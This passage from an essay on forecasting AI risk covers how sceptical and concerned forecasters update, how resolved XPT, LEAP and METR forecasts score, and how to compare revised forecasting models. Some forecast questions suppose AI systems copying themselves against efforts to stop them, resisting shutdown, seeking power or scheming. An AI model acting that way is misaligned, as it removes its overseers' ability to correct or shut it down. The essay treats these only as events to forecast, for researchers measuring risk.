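One reason is that a sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise the estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Another is that a question due in 2030 covers only the first seven of the 77 years between the study and 2100.

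Disagreement about the near future explained little of the gap between the participants' estimates of catastrophe. If they had agreed that an event would make catastrophe very likely and its absence would make it very unlikely, but disagreed about whether it would happen, finding out would have settled almost all of their disagreement. But if the sceptics had adopted the concerned group's 25% chance of the finding about copying and shutdown and kept their own views of what it would mean, the medians suggest that their estimate of catastrophe would have been roughly 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%, still far below 20%.

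This suggests that the two sides differ more in what they think events mean than in which events they expect. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also trusted long theoretical arguments more. Replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader suggested that predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

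The sides were closer on some distant questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the median concerned participant 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, and a few years of evidence may not settle it.

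There may also be better questions that nobody has found. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different aims will tend to seek power and resist shutdown, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. Yet a question about whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of it had no value for the median member of either group. One participant expected such demonstrations to be easy to produce, so the problem may have been this particular question rather than the idea behind it.

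People also differ in what would change their minds. The median value of each person's best question was 5.3% of the maximum possible in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics, well above either group's median for any single question due by 2030. Some of this advantage is probably luck, because the highest of more than 30 hasty ratings will tend to be too high. A team should still let each member choose some of their own questions.

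### Explaining away the answer

People often reinterpret an indicator once they know how it resolved. Writing down in advance how each result would change an estimate guards against this. Suppose the evaluator's report appears and Iris stays at 5%, saying that the model copied itself only because the test made it easy. Without a record, this might sound like careful judgment. But she wrote beforehand that this result would move her to 13%, so she now has to say what she has learned about the test that she didn't expect.

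If she would explain away every alarming answer but accept every reassuring one, her estimate has a 20% chance of staying at 5% and an 80% chance of falling to 3%. The average is 3.4%, so she expects to become less worried whatever the truth is. A colleague who would rise to 13% after a report but ignore its absence has the opposite bias, and his average is 6.6%. Both violate the martingale property, since neither average equals the current 5%. Comparing their written commitments with what they later do will reveal the bias.

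An honest forecaster may also find that "yes" covers events she would interpret in different ways. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people who expect AI to be dangerous may imagine an alarming version of an event, while sceptics imagine one that barely meets the criteria. In their study, a sceptic called James wrote in advance that AI systems might show the three abilities in a very weak form, and that a positive finding would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Some concerned participants expected a positive finding to reassure them, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities. These predictions are legitimate if people make them before the answer is known.

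A team can deal with this by splitting the answer. Iris might give a 5% chance to a report that a model copied itself against determined efforts to stop it, and a 15% chance to a report of copying under artificial conditions. She could then commit to 34% after the first and 6% after the second, which average to her original 13% when weighted by the chances of each report. The split raises the value of information from 6.8% to 12.4% of the maximum because the answer separates strong evidence from weak.

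It also has to be clear what the estimate assumes. If a government passes a strict AI law, the law may reduce the risk, but it may also be a sign that something frightening has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues found that most participants seemed to take both effects into account. This is the right approach when committing to update on the answer, but it means a higher estimate after a "yes" doesn't imply that the forecaster thinks the law is harmful.

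Most questions in both studies are due in 2030 or later, though some could resolve as "yes" at any time before then. One interview question is due in 2026 and requires two of three things: three review articles written solely by AI in respected academic journals, three commercial apps written solely by AI, or a survey in which most authors of leading mechanical engineering papers say they couldn't do their current research without AI. A judge could easily have trouble deciding what counts as "solely". McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants for new estimates once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether participants change their minds as they expected to.

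People's estimates can also change for reasons that none of the chosen questions cover. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of seven superforecasters in the conditional trees study roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether events or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios had changed the forecasters' minds.

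A team can separate the effect of an answer from everything else by renewing its commitments shortly before each answer is due. Suppose that by late 2028 other evidence has lowered Iris's estimate to 3%, and she now commits to 7% if a report appears and 2% if it does not. If a report appears the following week, the estimate she then makes should be compared with 7%, not the 13% she wrote two years earlier. She should record that estimate before discussing the report with colleagues, and keep both sets of commitments.

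## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts that superforecasters and experts had made on those questions in 2022, then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the risks up to 2100.

### The first 38 answers

Four of the questions were about AI performance on tests. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

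| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four reflect the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as one piece of evidence, the factor is only between 2 and 4.

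By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

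The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI. This made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI, so the result of comparing the two groups depends on the mix of questions. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

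Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts that nobody will use a nuclear weapon will score well every year until someone does. The rules' success is therefore weak evidence that they would accurately forecast the kind of sudden change that worries people about AI.

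The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual performance. If scores followed a bell curve, the median would beat roughly five in six individuals. It did not beat extending the trend line, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. A safety team can make the same comparisons by scoring its median alongside its members' forecasts and extending the trend line before anyone sees the result.

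### Forecasts of AI progress since then

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute also runs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Several of the developments the panel forecast have already happened or nearly happened.

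| Question | When asked | Median forecasts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | November–December 2025 | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
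| Year in which AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | Results published February 2026 | Superforecasters: 2028; experts: 2030; public: 2033 | Probable parity reported in July 2026 |

The experts' 2026 forecast for the programming question was clearly too low. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the test's 15 problems, and the question counts the best score on any set of problems, so the answer can't now be less than 33%. The result also looks like a forecast for 2030 that came true four or five years early, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a comment below the post points out how few problems the test had. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the four best models had solved one, and together they had solved three.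 The problems also change over time, so one easy set would raise the answer permanently.

The second question uses METR's measure of task difficulty, which is how long a human expert would need to do the task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest "time horizon" on this measure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast but not the experts' or the superforecasters', with more than seven months of the year left. People who answered in the survey's last three days could have seen this result first.

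A final figure far above 3.5 hours would not by itself show that anyone was badly calibrated, because outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's median half the time. To judge a single result, a scorer needs to know how much probability the forecaster gave to values that high. Scoring from medians alone requires many questions that don't all depend on the same advance in AI.

The ForecastBench milestone may also mean less than it seems. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of the forecasters who expected an early AI win also thought it would prove little. They objected that the human scores are old and that organisers test several AI systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass by chance. Matching the superforecasters also falls short of beating them.

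Other contests support the view that AI forecasters have nearly caught up. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. He says his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

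There are exceptions. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one well-known participant did worst, relative to the others, on a test of fixing software, and that two more did worst on a test of AI research engineering. All three had expected faster progress than occurred. (The forecasters behind the scenario AI 2027 have published their own scorecard, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026).)

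Another risk is that people revisit their forecasts mainly when the news has surprised them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) judged its writer's January forecasts of AI's programming ability much too conservative within weeks, although they were not due until December. The same writer's forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. A scorer who read only the post about underestimating AI would miss that the benchmark forecasts had been too high.

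One LEAP question was hard to interpret for a different reason. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute reported the answers as the probability of "rapid" AI progress, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her average expected share is about 26%, but the most likely share is 5%, and she could reasonably give either. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question but maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings.

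### Whether accurate forecasters see less risk

The institute compared each XPT participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with that person's estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When the institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, it found no consistent relationship between accuracy and any particular view of long-term risk. People often argue that we should trust the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk because superforecasters have good records, while others favor the experts because they were less wrong about AI. The comparison tested a more general version of both arguments.

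The forecasters who did best under reciprocal scoring had given lower estimates of risk. The new results don't add to the case for those estimates, because the forecasters who predicted events more accurately did not give lower estimates.

A correlation near zero is possible even if there is a real relationship, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose luck accounts for 70% of the variance in accuracy scores and skill for 30%. If the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk were 0.3, the expected correlation with the scores would be 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. Even with all 169 participants, chance would produce correlations between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 19 samples out of 20 if there were no relationship. The tournament could therefore easily have missed a relationship of this size.

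The participants were also similar in skill, since the organisers had chosen them for their records or their expertise, which makes it harder to see whether skill is correlated with particular beliefs. The overall score also combines forecasts about AI with forecasts about hydrogen prices. If people who expect rapid change did better on AI and worse on climate technology, the two effects could cancel out. A correlation based only on the AI questions would avoid this, but it would depend on even fewer outcomes, and most of those would reflect the same progress in language models.

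Another difficulty is that the two sides often expected similar things in the near future. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports much more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. If a worried expert and an unworried superforecaster both give an event a 20% chance, they get the same score whatever happens. Only questions on which their probabilities differ can favour one of them, so finding good cruxes is very important.

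Short-term and long-term forecasts may require different skills. A forecaster can do well over three years by knowing current trends and how slowly institutions change. An estimate for 2100 depends more on judging whether those trends will break and what would follow. The resolved questions hardly tested that judgment, so they give little reason to trust either side's estimate for 2100.

### Whether faster progress should raise estimates of risk

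The simplest argument for raising them is about timing. In the survey after the XPT, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. They gave that assumption a 13% chance. By the rule of total probability, they implicitly gave extinction a chance of about 0.11% if it proved false. If faster progress persuaded them to raise the 13% to 60%, their estimate of extinction should become

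0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11% ≈ 0.64%

This is nearly three times the original figure. (The calculation is rough because it combines separate medians.)

A second argument is that the results should make us trust the experts more. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, for an average of 1.7%. If the AI results favour the experts by a factor of 4, their weight rises to 80% and the average rises to 2.5%. The argument holds only if people who are right about test scores are also more likely to be right about extinction.

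Critics doubt that link because a person can be right that AI will soon solve hard mathematics problems and wrong about whether it will escape human control. Even when both groups assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070, the experts put the chance of extinction at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%. Most of their disagreement was therefore about what such systems would do, and progress on tests is weak evidence about that.

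*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody can build a useful quantitative model of existential risk from AI, and that better forecasts of AI's abilities do not provide one. The two sceptics who wrote it consider quantitative forecasting useful in general, and one of them advises LEAP.

LEAP's members seem to have become more impressed by AI without becoming much more worried about catastrophe. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic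 Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts in a later LEAP survey gave a 0.3% chance that AI will be involved in a catastrophe by 2030, and a 2% chance by 2050. The XPT's AI experts had given 0.35% and 5% in 2022. The two groups contain different people and may have used different definitions, so the lower figures don't show that anyone became less worried, but they also give no sign that several years of surprisingly fast progress raised experts' estimates.

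The timing argument seems sound but limited, and a team can calculate how much it should change their risk estimates. Each member estimates the risk if powerful AI arrives by some date and the risk if it doesn't, then recalculates the total using a new probability that it arrives by then. A larger increase would need evidence that the systems themselves are more dangerous than expected.

### Accuracy over five years or more

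The XPT questions that have resolved covered at most about three years, and evidence about longer horizons is scarce. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed that evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), looking for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He could not draw firm conclusions about the forecasts' accuracy, partly because most of them were vague or lacked probabilities.

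*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, is one of the few studies to use probabilities. They scored judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time for border changes.

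These results are mildly encouraging for AI experts, since they show that knowledge of a subject can help over decades. But the researchers chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. The number of nuclear-armed states grows slowly, while the abilities of AI systems have changed greatly within a few years. The results also show that expertise can help on one long-range question and not on another, so a team can't assume that it will help in forecasting extinction.

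The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts. The institute plans to check whether people who were accurate over three years remain accurate over eight, and whether the most accurate forecasters over eight years have different views about existential risk. The 2030 questions cover climate, nuclear weapons, labor force participation in rich countries, and American spending on computer research. The last two are more closely related to AI's effects on society than test scores are, but still only distantly related to extinction.

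The same problem of transfer applies to AI forecasters. The institute has begun to publish estimates of catastrophic risk from a group of leading language models, citing the models' accuracy on short-run questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that nobody yet knows how quickly that accuracy declines on other kinds of question. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions about what would happen if some condition held, which is the form many questions about AI risk take.

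### Scoring a forecast of timing before the event

A forecast of when an event will happen can be scored before the event happens. If it hasn't happened by today, the log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to "not yet". Suppose one forecaster gave a 30% chance that a developer would report a scheming model by now, and another gave 10%. With no report, the first scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 and the second scores ln 0.9 = −0.11. This is very weak evidence in favour of the second forecaster, by a factor of 0.9 / 0.7, or 1.29.

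The factor grows slowly. Suppose the first forecaster gives a 30% chance that a report will appear in any given year if none has appeared before, and the second gives 10%. It then takes about nine years without a report to reach a factor of 10 in favour of the second. A single report can reverse the result. If one first appears in the third year, the first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 14.7%, and the second had given it 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%. The evidence then favours the first by a factor of 1.8, despite the two years without a report.

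The final score replaces the interim score. Someone who gives an event no chance of ever happening has a perfect interim score of zero until it happens, when the score becomes minus infinity. A team should therefore not award prizes based on interim scores.

For this calculation, the scorer needs the probability that the forecaster gave to each period, so a median date is not enough. LEAP's forecasts of artificial general intelligence include such probabilities. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a 25% chance that, if they do, they will agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039. If there is no such agreement by the end of that year, this forecast will score ln 0.8 = −0.22, while a forecast of 60% would score ln 0.4 = −0.92. After 13 years, the outcome would therefore favour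 the experts' forecast by a factor of only two.

The method also applies to the milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI would match people at writing high-school essays by 2026, at working in retail by 2031 and at surgery by 2053. All three forecasts can be scored at the end of 2026 by assuming that each milestone's yearly chance of arriving stays constant until it arrives. The forecasts then imply a 50% chance for essays by that date, 37% for retail and 17% for surgery.

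AI systems can already write such essays but can't yet do the whole job of a shop assistant or a surgeon. The log scores are therefore ln 0.5 = −0.69 for essays, ln 0.63 = −0.46 for the shop assistant and ln 0.83 = −0.19 for the surgeon. A forecaster who had predicted later dates for all three milestones would have scored worse on essays and slightly better on the other two.

Scoring only the essays, because they are the milestone AI has reached, would be misleading. Suppose well-calibrated forecasters give each of 20 milestones a median forecast of 20 years, with the same constant yearly chance. After 10 years, AI should have reached about six of them. All six will have come at least 10 years before their median dates, so someone who looks only at those six will conclude that the forecasters expected progress to be far too slow. A fair test includes the other 14 by counting how many of the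 20 AI has reached. If the milestones are independent, ten or more would be a real warning, because well-calibrated forecasters would see that many only about 4% of the time.

The XPT's Olympiad question has the same problem. It asked when AI would win a gold medal, so the institute could give it a final score in 2025 only because AI had already reached that standard. The result favours the experts by a factor of 3.7. If AI had not yet reached it, the superforecasters would have deserved credit, by a factor of 1.07, for giving "not yet" a probability of 97.7% against the experts' 91.4%, but the question would have remained open and unscored. The three benchmark questions asked for scores instead of dates, so they came due however fast AI progressed. A team reviewing its own timing forecasts should pick a date in advance and score all of them on that day, including those on questions that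 are still open.

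## Telling whether a revised model is better than the old one

After scoring its old forecasts, a team will often change how it makes new ones. Suppose its estimate of some risk then rises from 20% to 50%. Colleagues will want to know whether the danger has grown. Nobody can answer that from the two numbers alone, because an estimate can change for four reasons:

- The team has new evidence, such as the result of another audit.
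- The team has a new estimation model, so it gets a different probability from the same evidence.
- Somebody has changed a definition or a measurement, so the estimate is now about something slightly different.
- The developer has replaced the AI system under study. The team then has a new question, and its answer does not revise the old estimate.

### Why one forecast moved by 18 months

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, publishes the reasons for its revisions. It is best known for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over coding and then become far more capable than humans during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo was the scenario's lead author, and Eli Lifland was a co-author.

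In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's model extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, to the length the forecaster thought an automated coder would need.

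| What changed | Reason |
|---|---|
| The group switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons | New measurement |
| It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New evidence |
| It shortened the time in which the horizon doubles from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Measurement, evidence and further analysis |
| Kokotajlo cut the horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one | New estimation model |

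Kokotajlo made the last change because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so evidence prompted it. But another forecaster could have been just as impressed and kept the requirement at three years.

The update does not divide the 18 months among these reasons, and a simplified calculation shows why that would be difficult. The calculation assumes that the horizon starts at 70 minutes, roughly the length of task that Opus 4.6 completes 80% of the time, and doubles at a constant rate. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours. The table shows how many months the horizon takes to reach the required length.

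| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 68 | 49 |
| One year | 59 | 43 |

These waits are longer than Kokotajlo's because his estimation model allows growth to accelerate. Together, the two changes shorten the wait by 25 months. The change in the requirement accounts for 9 of those months if the team makes it first, but only 6 if the team changes the doubling time first. Both figures are correct, so the team can report both or their average.

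Even the change in doubling time came partly from a change in measurement. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new version shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or from about 5.4 months to 4.3. The two trends used slightly different sets of AI systems, but the new measurement alone could account for most of Kokotajlo's change.

The same switch raised GPT-5's 50% time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither AI system had changed. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old measurement and 59 times on the new one. Someone who took GPT-4's figure from an old chart and GPT-5's from a new one would calculate a ratio of 25.

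### A record that keeps the reasons apart

To tell why a revised model's results differ from the old one's, a team has to run both versions on the same evidence and change one thing at a time. METR did this when it introduced new tasks and new software for running them. It published results for OpenAI's o3 with all four combinations of old and new tasks and software.

| o3's 50% time horizon | Old tasks | New tasks |
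|---|---|---|
| Old software | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| New software | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks added 22 minutes with the old software and 41 with the new. The new software subtracted 16 minutes on the old tasks and added 3 on the new ones. These figures are uncertain (METR's range for the 94-minute estimate, for example, is 49 to 171), but METR concluded that across all the systems, the tasks and random noise mattered more than the software.

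To compare a revised model with the old one later, a team needs to have kept a dated copy of each version, including any reasoning that isn't in a formula. It also needs a fixed list of questions with their exact wording, and the inputs as they stood on the day of each estimate, since other people may correct their published data afterwards. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a good example of a public record. It keeps the old and new versions of the measurement, links to the data and code, and lists every update by date.

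One entry in that list, for 3 March 2026, records the correction of a mistake. METR fits a curve to each AI system's results to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. For the strongest systems, this made the 50% horizon too long. Removing the penalty cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR had no new test results, so the whole change came from the estimation model.

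Storing a forecast's inputs also lets a team see which part went wrong. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective on the "bio anchors" model, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra used to forecast when powerful AI would arrive. She was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing power, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the retrospective puts the true figure at 200%. The predicted arrival date alone would not have shown that most of the error came from this one input.

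The record should also keep the estimation model's output separate from the forecaster's final judgment. In April 2025, two versions of the AI 2027 timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because he thought the model might be flawed or leave something out. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. If he had recorded only the model's output, nobody could check whether his adjustment helped.

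Another entry in that history mixes a change to the estimation model with new evidence. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections to the timelines model and "downlift", the finding from METR's trial that AI tools had slowed experienced developers down. The group would have to rerun the model with only one of these changes to determine how much of the two-year shift came from each.

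### Grading AI 2027 twice

The AI Futures Project has also graded its scenario by comparing the pace of actual progress with the pace it predicted. Early in 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put progress on the quantitative predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%.

Between the two gradings, the group dropped old predictions about benchmarks and computing power. It also replaced its single estimate of how much AI was speeding up research with two, one for public AI systems and one for companies' internal ones. These changes could make AI progress appear to have started catching up with the scenario even if it hadn't. The averaging method also affects the score. The first grading averaged within categories before combining them. Counting each of its 15 predictions equally, seven of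 which were about computing power, would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To find out whether progress sped up, the group would have to grade the same predictions by the same method at both dates.

Single predictions raise similar problems. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The group behind the forecast counted the best result as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, a rise equal to 19% of the predicted gain. An outside grading, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), credited the same AI system with 80%, a rise equal to 62% of the predicted gain. The two gradings probably relied on different test set-ups.

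The group found that METR's 80% time horizon had progressed at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the group's 2025 timelines model, but only 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve it originally published, which contained an error. A team should therefore save the numbers behind a graph as well as the graph.

The predicted effect of AI on research speed was harder to grade. After METR's trial, the group decided it had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario, and the prediction received a low grade. But the speed-up might have grown as fast as the group expected, from a lower starting point.

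Critics outside the group object to the measurement behind its forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, and reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would imply. If he is right, a revised model that perfectly predicts METR's next results could still be badly wrong about when AI will replace software engineers.

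The AI Futures Project had already accepted part of this objection. In August, it said it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and added two other ways to estimate the date. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo puts this speed-up at 2 times today and about 20 times for an automated coder, and expects the gain (the speed-up minus one) to double every five months. The gain would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19. If the speed-up today were only 1.2 times, the top of the range METR measured in a later study, it would take 33 months. METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

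The group also changed what its dates mean. It now assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for such delays, although some of the forecasters had not allowed for them. If a government does slow AI down, nobody will be able to score the new forecasts directly by comparing them with the actual dates.

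### Comparing two versions on the same questions

None of these gradings shows whether a new version forecasts better than the old one. To test that, a team freezes both versions, uses each to forecast the same questions, and scores only the questions that resolve afterwards. The team has to keep running the old version even though they no longer trust its forecasts.

For each question, the team calculates the gain by subtracting the new version's Brier score from the old version's. If the old estimate was 30% and the new one is 40%, the gain is 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13 if the event happens and 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07 if it doesn't.

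Suppose the average gain per question is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 40 questions, the standard error of the average is 0.10 / √40, or 0.016, so the gain is 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about one time in five. With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.01 and the same gain is 2 standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously. But 100 questions are too few to plan on, because even if the true gain is 0.02, the result will reach 2 standard errors only about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching it requires about 200 questions.

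Without the pairing, the team would need far more questions. Some questions have outcomes that nobody expected, so scores vary far more from question to question than between versions. Suppose each version's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the team tested the two versions on separate sets of questions, it would need about 1,250 questions in each set for a gain of 0.02 to reach 2 standard errors.

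METR's tests of its new software show the benefit of comparing results task by task. The uncertainty ranges for o3's time horizon with the old and new software overlapped almost completely. But when METR compared the results on each task, it found that o3 and GPT-4o had done significantly better with the old software.

If some of the questions depend on the same event, the standard error will be too small. METR faces a similar problem when estimating the uncertainty of its time horizons. It repeatedly takes a random sample of whole families of similar tasks, then of tasks within each family, then of attempts at each task, and recalculates the result each time. A team can resample groups of related questions in the same way.

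Better short-run forecasts may also have little bearing on the long-run question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI can expect it to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. A revised model that forecasts benchmarks better does not settle whether they are a good guide.

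### Checking at any time

A team that checks the paired test as answers come in, rather than waiting for all 100, is more likely to declare a winner when there is none. If two versions are equally good and the team checks after every tenth question, stopping as soon as the difference reaches 2 standard errors, it will wrongly declare a winner about 19% of the time by the hundredth question. With a single check at the end, it would do so about 5% of the time.

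A test based on the log score avoids this. For each question, the team divides the probability the new version gave to the actual outcome by the probability the old version gave it, then multiplies the ratios together.

| Old version | New version | Did it happen? | Ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | Yes | 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 10% | No | 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.13 | 1.69 |
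| 60% | 75% | No | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.63 | 1.05 |

The logarithm of the product is the new version's total log score minus the old one's. The product is also a Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds that the new version, rather than the old one, is right. After these three questions, someone who began with even odds should give the new version a 51% chance of being right. The product can be read this way only if each forecast takes account of the answers so far. If both versions made all their forecasts at the start and the questions are related, the product will overstate the evidence.

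Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, describes a way of testing forecasts by betting that lets us check the product after each answer without invalidating the test. An imaginary sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds. Before each answer is known, the sceptic chooses a factor by which to multiply the capital for each possible outcome. The factors can't be negative, and their average, weighted by the forecaster's probabilities, must be 1. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, the sceptic can't expect to make money.

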